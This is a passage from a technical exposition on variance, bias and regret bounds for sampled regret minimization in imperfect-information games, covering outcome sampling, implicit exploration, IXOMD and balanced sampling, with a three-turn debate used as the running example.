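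Importance weights multiply this randomness, which doesn't grow with depth on its own because the variance of any result between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4. External sampling, which tries all of the learner's moves, has neither a reach factor nor a mismatch factor, so only the outside randomness remains.

### The regret bound of 2009

The regret bounds of Lanctot and colleagues reflect this difference. Let $\delta$ be a lower limit on the probability with which the algorithm samples any complete game that chance and the opponent allow. For results between 0 and 1, the average regret of outcome sampling is, with probability at least $1-p$, no larger than

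$$\left(1+\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt p}\right)\cdot\frac1\delta\cdot\frac{M\sqrt A}{\sqrt T}.$$

The bound for external sampling is the same without the factor $1/\delta$. The constant $M$ depends on the shape of the tree and lies between $\sqrt X$ and $X$. To compute it, one takes each sequence of the learner's own moves, counts the information sets where the learner might move next, and adds the square roots of the counts. The first debater has $X=1+16+256=273$ information sets, and $M=1+8+64=73$.

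The regret bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, so an extra factor of $1/\delta$ in it multiplies the number of iterations needed by $1/\delta^2$. Under uniform play, the debater's own moves alone contribute a factor of 1/64 to $\delta$. Outcome sampling would then need $64^2=4{,}096$ times as many iterations as external sampling for the same guarantee. An iteration takes 64 debates with external sampling and one with outcome sampling, so outcome sampling would need 64 times as many debates.

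The true $\delta$ is even smaller because it includes the probabilities of the opponent's moves and the judge's leaning. When those probabilities cancel from the estimate, including them makes the bound looser than necessary.

### From the largest estimate to the variance

A bound based on $\delta$ takes no account of how often the extreme estimates occur. In *Generalized Sampling and Variance in Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2012), Gibson, Lanctot and colleagues proved a bound that does. It applies to any unbiased estimator of counterfactual values, as long as the estimates are bounded and regret matching turns them into policies. With probability at least $1-p$, the average regret is at most

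$$\left(\hat\Delta+\frac{\sqrt{\text{Var}}}{\sqrt p}\right)\cdot\frac{X\sqrt A}{\sqrt T}.$$

Here $\hat\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between the estimated values of two moves at the same information set, and $\text{Var}$ is the largest variance of any estimated regret over all information sets, moves and iterations. If two estimators have the same $\hat\Delta$, the one with the lower variance has the better guarantee. But the bound still depends on the largest estimate, because $\hat\Delta$ is of order $1/\delta$ for outcome sampling.

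A more general version of the bound also covers biased estimators. It adds terms for the bias and for the covariance of the errors. Neither term shrinks as the number of games grows, so an estimator with a fixed bias keeps a fixed error in the bound.

Gibson and colleagues used the theorem to motivate a new estimator. In a step they call probing, their algorithm plays one game to its end from each untried move, following the current policies, and uses the result instead of zero as the estimate for that move.

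At the first decision of a six-card version of Goofspiel, probing reduced the average variance of the estimates from 0.295 with ordinary sampling to 0.133. The variance was measured in each of 1,000 iterations by computing each estimator 1,000 times without changing the policies. In the seven-card version, probing reached the final exploitability of ordinary sampling in nearly half the time. At the end of the runs, its results were better by 31% in Goofspiel, 10% in Bluff and 18% in a simplified Texas Hold'em, although the difference in Bluff was not statistically significant.

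These experiments support the link between variance and speed, but the conditions were mild. At each decision the algorithm sampled several moves, always including those the experimenters expected to matter most. Probing also requires restarting the game from an intermediate position, which a learner with trajectory feedback cannot do.

### A bound for any algorithm and any unbiased estimate

In *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (2020), Farina, Kroer and Sandholm gave a tighter analysis that separates the learning algorithm from the loss estimates it receives. Any low-regret algorithm can be used, and it treats the estimated losses as if they were the true ones. Its regret against a comparison policy $u$ can then be measured in estimated losses, as $\tilde R^T(u)$, or in true losses, as $R^T(u)$.

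In any single game, the difference between the two is zero on average, whatever happened in earlier games. The total difference after $T$ games therefore behaves like a gambler's winnings from $T$ fair bets. The stake of each bet is limited by the size of the estimates. A standard result on such sequences, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, says that large total winnings are very unlikely. For results between 0 and 1, it gives

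$$R^T(u)\le\tilde R^T(u)+(1+\hat C)\sqrt{2T\ln(1/p)}$$

with probability at least $1-p$. The constant $\hat C$ limits how far the estimated losses of two policies can differ in one game. It is 1 for external sampling. For outcome sampling, it is one over the smallest own reach probability under the sampling policy, which makes it 64 for the uniform debater.

The main improvement is in how the bound depends on $p$, the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. The 2009 bound contains $\sqrt{1/p}$, while the new one contains $\sqrt{\ln(1/p)}$. When $p$ is one in a million, these are 1,000 and 3.7. The constant also no longer includes the opponent's and chance's probabilities. A sampling policy balanced to the shape of the tree can keep $\hat C$ at or below $XA$, the number of pairs of an information set and a move.

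The inequality covers one comparison policy fixed in advance, but the best policy in hindsight depends on how the games went. One way to cover that policy too is to apply the inequality to every deterministic policy at once. The first debater has $4^{21}$ of them, not counting choices at turns that its own earlier moves rule out. Covering them all at 95% confidence makes the added term about 3.3 times as large.

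A larger gap is that $\tilde R^T(u)$ also depends on the estimates. An algorithm that receives losses of 64 can have much more regret than one that receives losses of at most 1. Bai and colleagues point out that the 2020 paper doesn't bound $\tilde R^T(u)$ for sampled losses, so it doesn't fully establish how many games a learner needs.

Farina and colleagues compared regret matching with two other low-regret methods, online mirror descent and follow-the-regularized-leader. Both use a step size, chosen by the user, to limit how far the policy moves in response to the estimates. With external sampling, both methods beat regret matching in a version of Battleship, and follow-the-regularized-leader was clearly better in a small pursuit game. With outcome sampling, regret matching did significantly better in two of the four games shown, even though each estimate was the average of 100 sampled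 games. Farina and colleagues suggest that the higher variance makes the other two methods more sensitive to the step size. They omitted the small pursuit game from the main comparison because ten runs were too noisy to support a conclusion.

### Why the largest weight overstates the cost

Under uniform play, a given sequence of statements gets an estimate of 64 at most once in 64 debates on average, so a bound that allows for an error this large in every debate is too pessimistic.

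Farina and colleagues also derived a version of their inequality whose main term is proportional to the square root of the sum of the actual variances. The largest estimate appears only in a separate term that hardly grows with $T$. For the uniform debater, the estimated loss of any deterministic comparison policy has a second moment of at most 64, so its standard deviation is at most 8. With six moves among ten options, the standard deviation is at most 1,000, although the largest estimate is a million. The bound on the standard deviation still grows exponentially with the number of moves, but with half the exponent of the largest estimate.

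The learner's estimate of its own loss varies even less. When the learner samples from its current policy, each estimated loss is divided by the learner's own reach probability, and computing its expected loss multiplies by the same probability, so the two cancel. In the debate, this gives $\frac1{64}\times 64=1$ after a defeat and 0 after a win, which matches the observed result. The amplification affects only comparisons with policies that the learner rarely follows.

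A similar cancellation limits the second moments in the regret analysis, as it did for a single move. In a game tree, let $\rho(x)$ be the probability that chance and the opponent contribute to reaching $x$. The learner visits $x$ and makes move $a$ there with probability $\rho(x)\,\mu_{1:h}(x,a)$, and the estimate is then at most $1/\mu_{1:h}(x,a)$. Therefore

$$\sum_{x,a}\mu_{1:h}(x,a)\;\mathbb E\bigl[\hat\ell_h(x,a)^2\bigr]\;\le\;\sum_{x,a}\mu_{1:h}(x,a)\cdot\frac{\rho(x)}{\mu_{1:h}(x,a)}\;=\;\sum_{x,a}\rho(x)\;\le\;XA.$$

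The learner's probabilities cancel, however small they become. For the first debater, $XA=1{,}092$, but the actual sum is at most 64. This is because only the third turn carries a loss, and for each of the debater's 16 possible pairs of earlier statements, the probabilities of the opponent's replies add up to 1.

In a bandit problem, the corresponding bound of $A$ leads to regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$, which suggests that $\sqrt{XAT}$ might be possible here. Bai and colleagues achieved this rate, up to factors of $H$ and logarithms, by combining implicit exploration with balanced policies. With all constants included, their theorem guarantees the example debater an average regret of at most 0.1 at 95% confidence after about 1.8 billion debates. The 2009 bound requires about 470 billion, even when $\delta$ includes only the debater's own probabilities. Both figures are worst-case guarantees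 and are poor guides to how many debates a learner would typically need.

The cancellation depends on weighting each entry by the learner's current policy, so it does not carry over to the estimated loss of a comparison policy, which uses different weights. If the learner now makes some sequence of statements only once in 10,000 debates, a single defeat after it produces an estimated loss of 10,000. A policy that always makes those statements then appears to have lost 10,000 times. Such errors balance out on average, but they can ruin an individual run. Fiegel and colleagues note that the unbiased estimate works well in expectation, but its variance is too large for acceptable bounds that hold with high probability.

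### A cost that no estimator avoids

A better estimator can reduce the number of sampled plays needed to the order of $XA$, but in some games no estimator can reduce it further. Bai and colleagues proved this limit with a game that has no opponent, no hidden information and no chance events before the final reward. The learner makes $H$ moves, with $A$ options each time, and then receives a single reward of 1 or 0, with a probability that depends on the complete sequence of moves.

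Each of the $A^H$ sequences can have any probability of winning, regardless of the others' probabilities, so the game is a bandit problem with $A^H$ options, or arms. Any bandit problem with that many arms can be turned into such a game by labeling each arm with a sequence. When the game-learning algorithm plays a sequence, we pull the matching arm and report its reward as the result of the game. The algorithm then has the same regret in the game as in the bandit problem, so its regret can't always be below the order of $\sqrt{A^HT}$, the known lower bound for bandits.

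The learner in this game has $1+A+\dots+A^{H-1}$ information sets, which is less than twice the last term, so the limit is also of order $\sqrt{XAT}$. When both players have to learn, finding policies with exploitability $\varepsilon$ takes at least on the order of $(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ games.

In the hard cases that Fiegel and colleagues use in their proof, every sequence wins half the time except one, which wins slightly more often. Games with the other sequences give no information about whether this one is better. To tell a winning rate of 60% from one of 50%, the learner needs on the order of 100 games with that sequence. Since it doesn't know which sequence to test, it has to test them all, which takes about 6,400 games for 64 sequences and about 100 million for a million. Fiegel and colleagues also extended the limit to guarantees that hold with high probability, where the required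 number of games grows with the logarithm of the desired confidence.

The limit applies to every method that learns from complete games, whether or not it uses importance weights. Baselines can remove noise from results the learner has seen, but they give no information about the winning rate of an unrelated sequence. Even external sampling would not help in the hard game, because it tries all of the learner's moves and would therefore play every sequence in every iteration.

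Under perfect recall, different sequences of a player's own moves never lead to the same information set, so $X$ grows exponentially with the depth of the game. With $A$ options at each of $H$ turns, $X$ is at least $(A^H-1)/(A-1)$, which is 21 for three turns with four options and 111,111 for six turns with ten. If an algorithm needs a number of games proportional to $XA$, that number therefore grows exponentially with depth, even if the algorithm's dependence on $X$ is optimal.

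Depth is only one way to get a large $X$. Bai and colleagues mention a second hard example, in which chance draws one of $X$ situations and the learner then makes a single move. Knowing the best move in one situation doesn't help the learner find the best move in another. The same limit of $\sqrt{XAT}$ applies.

### Games that escape the exponential growth

The limit grows exponentially only when many combinations of moves have separate, unknown results. In a counterexample from Fiegel and colleagues, the learner picks one of $K$ options at the first turn, has a single forced move at every later turn, and receives the same reward at each of the $H$ turns. The total number of available moves is $HK$, not of order $A^H$. With four options at the start and 20 turns, the learner must compare four alternatives, whereas it would have to compare 1.1 trillion if it had four options at every turn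 and one final reward. The minimum regret in the game with forced moves is of order $H\sqrt{KT}$, where the factor $H$ appears only because the rewards add up to as much as $H$.

Rewards for individual moves can help too. If each of the debater's three statements earned its own reward, and no statement affected another's reward, the debater would have to learn only 12 average rewards instead of 64, provided it knew that the rewards were independent. An algorithm that treats every transcript as a separate information set would still learn each of the 256 possible third turns from scratch.

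In other games, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. In chess, the best continuation hardly depends on which sequence was played, so a learner can pool what it observes after all of them. Bai and colleagues cite work showing that learners can efficiently find equilibria from played games in this setting, where the games have no tree structure and are known as Markov games. These results require both players to see the full position, so they don't carry over to games with hidden information.

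The example debate has none of these features. Every turn offers four real choices, the only reward comes at the end, and once two transcripts differ, they never become the same again. A debater could still learn faster if similar transcripts tended to receive similar verdicts, which is the main hope for debates between language models. The lower bound doesn't rule this out, because it relies on games in which the result of one sequence gives no information about the result of any other.

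## Implicit exploration and the bias it accepts

Implicit exploration keeps one rare result from ruining a whole run, at the price of estimates that are too low on average.

### How a good average hides bad runs

The expected regret of EXP3 is of order $\sqrt{AT}$ up to a logarithmic factor, but the regret of a single run can be very far from this average. In *On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, Pogodin and Lattimore (2019) proved that for a large class of algorithms that use the unbiased estimate, the variance of the regret is typically of order $T^2$, the largest order possible when losses lie between 0 and 1. The standard deviation therefore grows in proportion to $T$, while the average grows only with $\sqrt T$.

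A problem with two options shows how this can happen. Over 10,000 rounds, option A has a loss of 0 in every round of the first half and 1 in every round of the second half. Option B has a loss of 0.3 per round in the first half and 0 afterwards. B is better overall because its total loss is 1,500, compared with 5,000 for A. EXP3, with its usual step size of $\eta=0.0083$, soon plays A more often than B. Suppose that B's probability has fallen to 1 in 20,000 when 2,000 rounds of the first half remain.

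In about 90% of runs from this point, the learner doesn't pick B again before halfway. B's estimated total loss is then about 1,190. A's losses pass that figure about 1,190 rounds into the second half, and the learner switches to B. The learner's total loss ends at about 1,270, which is 230 less than B's actual total, so the regret is negative. This is possible because the learner switched options at a good moment, which the comparison policy can't do.

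In the other 10% of runs, the learner picks B at least once, and the estimate for that round is $0.3\times 20{,}000=6{,}000$. A can lose only 5,000 in the second half, so B looks worse than A for the rest of the run. The learner stays with A to the end and has a regret of about 3,600. The two cases average out to about 130, below the 167 that the bound on EXP3's expected regret allows. The bound is correct, but it does not show how large the regret can be in a single run.

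Averages are even less informative when the opponent also learns. Neu (2015) points out in *Explore no more* that most bounds for adversarial bandits concern the pseudo-regret, which compares the learner with the option that does best on average over all runs. An opponent that reacts to the learner can make different options best in different runs, so the learner can have high regret in every run despite a low pseudo-regret. The link between regret and exploitability applies to the actual regret in the run that produced the policies.

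### A constant in the denominator

*Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations* (Kocák, Neu and colleagues, 2014) introduced implicit exploration for a slightly different problem, in which the learner also sees the losses of some options it didn't pick. In the paper's example, a website assigns news feeds to users, and two feeds sometimes carry the same content, so a user's response to one reveals the response to the other. An earlier algorithm for this problem mixed in random picks from a computed set of options. To compute the set, it had to know before each pick which options would reveal which others.

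Kocák and colleagues replaced these random picks with what they call "merely pretending to explore". The learner picks exactly as its policy prescribes, and only the estimate changes. If the policy picks option $a$ with probability $\mu_t(a)$, the implicit exploration (IX) estimate is

$$\tilde\ell_t(a)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\ell_t(a)}{\mu_t(a)+\gamma}&\text{if the learner picked }a,\\[2ex]0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

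With side observations, the probability of seeing the option's loss replaces $\mu_t(a)$. The learner can calculate this probability after it picks an option, so it no longer needs to know in advance what each option would reveal.

The table gives the effect of $\gamma=0.01$ when the true loss is 1.

| Probability of the option | Unbiased estimate when picked | IX estimate when picked | Mean of the IX estimate | Second moment, unbiased | Second moment, IX |
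|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.96 | 0.98 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.91 | 10 | 8.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 100 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 91 | 0.09 | 1,000 | 8.3 |

The mean and second moment barely change for an option the learner picks half the time. For one it picks once in 1,000 rounds, the second moment falls by a factor of about 120, and the mean falls from 1 to 0.09. No estimate can exceed $1/\gamma=100$. The second moment is at most $1/(4\gamma)=25$, which it reaches when the option's probability equals $\gamma$.

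Averaging over more rounds reduces noise but not bias. If the option's probability stayed at 0.001, the average of the unbiased estimates would become more accurate than the average of the IX estimates after about 1,200 rounds. Algorithms with IX therefore use a smaller $\gamma$ for longer runs, usually proportional to $1/\sqrt T$.

### Why the bias leads to exploration

Underestimating the loss of a rare option makes it look better than it is, so the learner returns to it. Suppose one option loses 0.5 per round and another loses 0.8. If the learner picks the worse option with probability $\mu$, its estimated loss grows by $0.8\,\mu/(\mu+\gamma)$ per round on average. As $\mu$ falls, this rate falls too, until it matches the 0.5 of the better option. From then on neither option gains on the other, and $\mu$ stays roughly where it is. For a better option with loss $\ell^*$ and a worse one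 with loss $\ell$, this happens at about

$$\mu=\gamma\cdot\frac{\ell^*}{\ell-\ell^*},$$

which is 1.7% of rounds in the example with $\gamma=0.01$. The learner never decides to explore, but it keeps picking the worse option at this rate anyway.

With $\gamma$ proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, such a rate adds up to about order $\sqrt T$ picks over the whole run. Neu saw this in several experiments, where algorithms with IX picked every option roughly $\sqrt T$ times although nothing in them required it.

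The same change to a reward estimate would discourage exploration. Suppose the learner picks an option with probability 0.001 and that option earns 0.8, while the option it usually picks earns 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.01$, dividing by $\mu+\gamma$ lowers the rare option's average estimate to 0.07, so the better option looks far worse and the learner drops it. If the learner estimates losses instead, the two options lose 0.2 and 0.5, and the rare option's average estimate is 0.02, so the learner comes back to it. Algorithms that estimate rewards therefore need an upward bias. EXP3.P, which Auer and colleagues designed for high-probability guarantees, adds a bonus of $\beta/\mu_t(a)$ to every option's estimated reward, with a small constant $\beta$, and also mixes in random picks.

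Implicit exploration (IX) needs losses that are not negative, because its larger denominator moves a negative loss up towards zero and makes a good rare move look worse. *Generalized Bandit Regret Minimizer Framework in Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Game* (Meng and Gao, 2022) therefore shifts and rescales payoffs before applying IX, so that a payoff $v$ between −1 and 1 becomes a loss of $(1-v)/2$.

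### A limit on overestimation

Neu showed that the IX estimates rarely add up to much more than the true losses. With probability at least $1-p$, the following holds for every option at once:

$$\sum_{t\le T}\bigl(\tilde\ell_t(a)-\ell_t(a)\bigr)\le\frac{\ln(A/p)}{2\gamma}.$$

For a given $\gamma$, the limit doesn't depend on the number of rounds or on how rare the option became. In the two-option problem above, Neu's recommended $\gamma=\eta/2$ is 0.0042, and the limit at 95% confidence is about 440. The single pick of B that added 6,000 to the unbiased total would add only $0.3/(0.00005+0.0042)\approx 71$, delaying the learner's switch to B by about 70 rounds.

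The limit only restricts how far the estimates can exceed the true losses, so they can still be far too low. This is enough for a regret bound because the harmful error is overestimating the loss of the best option, which can make the learner's estimated regret low when its true regret is high. Underestimating that loss makes the best option look even better and can only raise the estimated regret.

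The proof compares the IX estimate with the unbiased estimate $\hat\ell=\ell/\mu$ for a picked option. Because losses are at most 1, replacing $\gamma$ by $\gamma\ell$ in the denominator can only raise the estimate, so

$$\tilde\ell\;\le\;\frac{\ell}{\mu+\gamma\ell}\;=\;\frac1{2\gamma}\cdot\frac{2\gamma\hat\ell}{1+\gamma\hat\ell}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\gamma}\ln\bigl(1+2\gamma\hat\ell\bigr).$$

The last step uses the inequality $z/(1+z/2)\le\ln(1+z)$ for $z\ge0$. Multiplying by $2\gamma$ and taking exponentials removes the logarithm. Since $\hat\ell$ is right on average,

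$$\mathbb E\bigl[e^{2\gamma\tilde\ell}\bigr]\le 1+2\gamma\,\mathbb E[\hat\ell]=1+2\gamma\ell\le e^{2\gamma\ell}.$$

The exponential of $2\gamma$ times the total overestimate so far starts at 1 and, by the last inequality, never grows on average, so its mean after $T$ rounds is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the exponential then exceeds $A/p$ with probability at most $p/A$. Taking logarithms gives the limit for one option, and adding the failure probabilities of all $A$ options gives the limit for all of them at once.

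For the option with probability 0.001 and $\gamma=0.01$, the average of $e^{2\gamma\tilde\ell}$ is about 1.005, below the required limit of $e^{0.02}\approx1.020$. Without the added constant, the unbiased estimate of 1,000 would make the exponential $e^{20}$ about once in 1,000 rounds, and the average would be about 485,000.

EXP3-IX is EXP3 with IX estimates and no random picks. When the user tunes it for a chosen confidence $1-p$, the leading term of Neu's bound on its regret is $2\sqrt{2AT\ln(A/p)}$. That is twice the bound on EXP3's expected regret, with $\ln(A/p)$ in place of $\ln A$. The best earlier bound of this kind had a constant of 5.15 instead of $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$. Another choice of parameters gives a somewhat weaker bound for every confidence level at once, and shrinking the parameters over time removes the need to know $T$. The analysis requires the user to fix the parameters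 in advance, whereas Kocák and colleagues had adapted theirs to what the learner observed. Their guarantee, however, covers only the expected regret.

Neu also compared the algorithms on a problem with ten options and a million rounds. Eight options lost half the time and the ninth lost 40% of the time. The tenth lost 60% of the time in the first half and 10% in the second, so a learner had to detect the change. Neu multiplied the recommended parameters by factors from 0.01 to 100 and ran each setting 50 times. EXP3-IX had much lower regret than EXP3.P. After the losses changed, EXP3-IX was also much less sensitive to its parameters than plain EXP3.

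### Random moves and clipped weights

If the learner picks at random a share $\varepsilon$ of the time, its unbiased estimates are at most $A/\varepsilon$, the same cap that IX gives with $\gamma=\varepsilon/A$. Kocák and colleagues describe both as ways to trade bias for variance, with random moves distorting the learner's choices and IX distorting its estimates.

In the long run, random moves make the learner pick each worse option at a rate of at least $\gamma$, however bad it is. With IX, the rate is $\gamma\,\ell^*/(\ell-\ell^*)$, so the learner picks very bad options less often. If the best option loses 0.1 per round and another loses 0.9, random moves add $0.8\gamma$ to the regret per round and IX adds $0.1\gamma$. With losses of 0.5 and 0.6, random moves add only $0.1\gamma$ and IX adds $0.5\gamma$, because under IX the learner keeps returning to an option that is almost as good.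 Neu's argument against random moves is based on problems of the first kind, where many options have high losses and forced picks raise the regret at a steady rate.

Clipping, a simpler way to cap the weights, divides the loss by the larger of $\mu$ and $\gamma$. For $\gamma=0.01$ and an option with probability 0.001, the clipped estimate of a loss of 1 is 100 and its mean is 0.1, close to the IX values of 91 and 0.09. For options with a probability above $\gamma$, clipping changes nothing, so it causes no bias. The IX estimate always lies between half the clipped estimate and the whole of it, so clipping is less biased.

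But clipped estimates don't satisfy Neu's limit. Suppose an option loses 1 in each of 10,000 rounds and always has a probability of exactly $\gamma=0.01$. Clipping doesn't change its estimates, so their total averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,000. With two options and 95% confidence, Neu's limit allows the total to exceed the true loss by 184, and the clipped total goes over that limit in more than 40% of runs. The IX total averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of about 500, so it practically never gets that high. IX leaves room for random fluctuations because it lowers the estimates for moderately rare options, which clipping leaves unchanged.

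Other estimates do satisfy the limit. Neu notes that two intermediate expressions in the proof, $\ell/(\mu+\gamma\ell)$ and $\ln(1+2\gamma\ell/\mu)/(2\gamma)$, would work equally well in the standard bandit problem. For a loss of 1 at a probability of 0.001, the first equals 91 and the second 152, so the second is less biased than IX.

### Implicit exploration in a game tree

Kozuno and colleagues extended IX to games with many moves in an algorithm called implicit exploration online mirror descent (IXOMD). It adds the constant to the learner's own reach probability, so the estimate for a visited information set and move is

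$$\tilde\ell_h(x_h,a_h)=\frac{1-r_h}{\mu_{1:h}(x_h,a_h)+\gamma},$$

and all other entries are zero. The cap of $1/\gamma$ holds at every depth. Random moves can't achieve this, since their smallest reach probability shrinks with every turn. With six turns, ten options and 40% random moves, the unbiased estimate could still reach 244 million.

The same constant biases estimates more at late turns than at early ones. Under uniform play in the example debate with $\gamma=0.01$, it would lower an estimate at the first turn by 4% and one at the third turn by 39%. After a defeat, the estimate for the third statement would be 39 instead of the unbiased 64.

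After each game, online mirror descent picks the policy that minimizes

$$\eta\,\langle\mu,\tilde\ell^{\,t}\rangle+D(\mu\,\|\,\mu^t).$$

The first term favours policies with a low estimated loss. The second penalizes distance from the current policy $\mu^t$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the move probabilities have changed at each information set, weighted by the new policy's own probability of reaching that set.

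This minimization seems to involve the whole tree, but the solution changes only the information sets that the game visited. The algorithm works back from the last turn. Write $\mu_h$ for the probability with which the current policy makes the move played at turn $h$, and set $Z_{H+1}=1$. Then

$$Z_h=1-\mu_h+\mu_h\,e^{-\eta\tilde\ell_h}Z_{h+1}.$$

The algorithm multiplies the probability $\mu_h$ of the move played by $e^{-\eta\tilde\ell_h}Z_{h+1}/Z_h$ and divides the probability of every other move at that turn by $Z_h$. At the last turn, this is the Hedge update. At earlier turns, the factor $Z_{h+1}$ also accounts for the losses estimated later in the game.

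Take a debater who plays uniformly, with $\eta=0.05$, and loses.

| Turn | Estimated loss | $Z_h$ | New probability of the statement made | New probability of each other statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39 | 0.786 | 0.045 | 0.318 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.946 | 0.208 | 0.264 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.987 | 0.240 | 0.253 |

The loss mainly lowers the probability of the last statement. The probability of the first barely falls, since the debater could follow it with 15 other pairs of statements. A win would have left the policy unchanged.

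An update changes at most $HA$ probabilities, or 12 in the debate. The learner doesn't need a list of information sets in advance, only the moves available at those it reaches. It can also track the average policy exactly. The move probabilities at an information set stay fixed between visits, so the learner can add all the missing weight in one step at the next visit.

### Choosing the constant

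To bound the regret against a comparison policy $\mu'$, Kozuno and colleagues split it into three sums:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{t}\langle\mu^t,\ell^t-\tilde\ell^{\,t}\rangle}_{\text{error in the learner's loss}}+\underbrace{\sum_t\langle\mu',\tilde\ell^{\,t}-\ell^t\rangle}_{\text{error in the comparison loss}}+\underbrace{\sum_t\langle\mu^t-\mu',\tilde\ell^{\,t}\rangle}_{\text{optimization}}.$$

The first sum grows when the learner underestimates its own loss. Each of the $XA$ entries contributes a bias of at most $\gamma$ per game, so the total bias is at most $\gamma TXA$. Chance adds at most $H\sqrt{2T\iota}$, where $\iota=\ln(3HXA/p)$.

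The second sum grows when the learner overestimates the comparison policy's loss. Neu's bound applies to the tree almost unchanged and limits the overestimate of each entry to $\iota/(2\gamma)$. The comparison policy weights the entries by its reach probabilities, which add up to at most $X$, so the sum is at most $X\iota/(2\gamma)$.

The third sum is the regret of mirror descent if the estimates were the true losses. It is at most

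$$\frac{X\ln A}{\eta}+\eta(1+H)TXA+\frac{\eta(1+H)H\iota}{2\gamma}.$$

Thus $\gamma$ is in the numerator of one main term and the denominator of the other. The two terms are equal at $\gamma=\sqrt{\iota/(2TA)}$, where their sum is $X\sqrt{2TA\iota}$. With a suitable step size, the total regret is of order $X\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithms and powers of $H$, with probability at least $1-p$. The bound holds even if an adversary changes the opponent's policy and the game each time it is played. If both players use the algorithm, the exploitability of their average policies shrinks as $(X\sqrt A+Y\sqrt B)/\sqrt T$.

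For the example debater, these bounds guarantee an average regret of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence after about 2.8 billion debates. The next table shows the two main terms, per debate, when the constant is ten times too small or too large for that many debates.

| $\gamma$ | Bias in the learner's own loss | Overestimate of the comparison loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000023 | 0.003 | 0.255 | 0.26 |
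| 0.000023 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 0.00023 | 0.255 | 0.003 | 0.26 |

If the constant $\gamma$ is too small, the estimates behave like unbiased ones, and a few huge values can make a good policy look bad for a long time. More games reduce this problem, but they don't fix the bias from too large a constant, which makes the estimated losses of rare moves so low that the learner keeps making them. For the two options with losses of 0.5 and 0.8, $\gamma=1$ would make the learner pick the worse one in a third of all rounds, however long it played.

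The best value of $\gamma$ depends on $X$ only through a logarithm, so the learner can set it well without knowing the size of the tree. A learner that knows only the number of games $T$ can set $\gamma=\eta=1/\sqrt T$ and still get regret of order $XA\sqrt T$.

Earlier methods for the same setting had weaker guarantees. Kozuno and colleagues cite one by Farina and Sandholm that mixes an exploration policy into the learner's play. Its exploitability bound holds with high probability but shrinks only as $T^{-1/4}$, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many games, compared with 100 times for IXOMD. Another method matched IXOMD's $1/\sqrt T$ rate, but only in expectation. Kozuno and colleagues conjectured that the factor $X in their bound could be reduced to $\sqrt X$, and Bai and colleagues later achieved this by scaling the constant to the shape of the tree.

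### High-probability guarantees with unbiased estimates

*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* controls bad runs without IX. It keeps the unbiased estimate and changes how the policy responds to it. It again uses mirror descent, but measures distance with the log-barrier, the negative sum of the logarithms of the probabilities, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero.

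The effect is easiest to see for a single move. Leaving aside a regularization term and the rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to 1, a step with the log-barrier adds $\eta\hat\ell$ to $1/\mu$. Since $\hat\ell=\ell/\mu$, the new probability is

$$\frac{1}{1/\mu+\eta\,\ell/\mu}=\frac{\mu}{1+\eta\ell}.$$

The small probability in the estimate's denominator cancels. In the two-option problem, the estimate of 6,000 for option B would make EXP3 multiply B's weight by $e^{-50}$, about $2\times10^{-22}$. With the same step size, the log-barrier update divides B's probability by 1.0025.

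The resulting guarantee holds with high probability and covers both players' current policies at every point in training, so the players don't need to average their policies. The exploitability of the current policies shrinks as $t^{-1/4}$ after $t$ games, up to logarithmic factors. This is slower than the $1/\sqrt T$ rate for averaged policies, but no method can guarantee a faster rate for current policies when the players don't tell each other their moves. The proof doesn't compute the constants, which, according to the paper, are expected to be high in theory but reasonable in practice.

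The same method works on game trees, but each update involves the whole tree, so it loses the main practical advantage of IXOMD. The example debater would have to recompute 1,092 probabilities after every debate, instead of at most 12 under IXOMD. It is an open question whether updating only along the visited path could give the same guarantee.

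## Sampling policies balanced to the shape of the tree

In most games, some moves lead to far more decisions than others. In poker, for example, folding ends the hand, while calling can lead to many further decisions. If a learner picks its exploratory moves uniformly, both moves get the same share of its games, so each decision in the larger part of the tree gets much less data. A balanced exploration policy corrects this by choosing each move with probability proportional to the size of the subtree that follows it.

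### Why uniform play neglects large subtrees

Suppose a debater opens with one of two statements. The opponent has one possible answer to the first and nine to the second, and uses those nine equally often. When the debater speaks again, it has ten information sets, one behind the first opening and nine behind the second. Under uniform play, half of all debates reach the single information set behind the first opening, and each of the other nine gets one debate in 18. If the debater instead picks the first opening with probability 1/10 and the second with probability 9/10, each of the ten gets one debate in ten.

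The same imbalance appears in the importance weights. For a policy the learner wants to evaluate, we can see it by dividing that policy's own reach probability at each second-turn information set by the sampling policy's, then adding up the ratios.

| Sampling policy | Probability of the second opening | Sum for a policy that always uses the first opening | Sum for a policy that always uses the second |
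|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 9 × 2 = 18 |
| Balanced | 0.9 | 1 × 10 = 10 | 9 × 1.11 = 10 |

The worst case is 18 under uniform play and 10 under balanced play. No other split brings the worst case below 10, because moving probability towards one opening raises the sum for the other.

*Local and adaptive mirror descents in extensive-form games* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound that depends on this sum for a learner that collects all its games with one fixed sampling policy. With high probability, the learner's true regret exceeds the larger of its estimated regret and zero by at most $4\sqrt{\iota H\kappa T}$, where $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor and $\kappa$ is the worst-case sum of ratios over all the learner's turns and moves. The number of games needed to make the average error per game small is therefore proportional to $\kappa$. The smallest possible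 $\kappa$ is the total number of moves in the learner's tree, which is $XA$ when every information set has $A$ moves.

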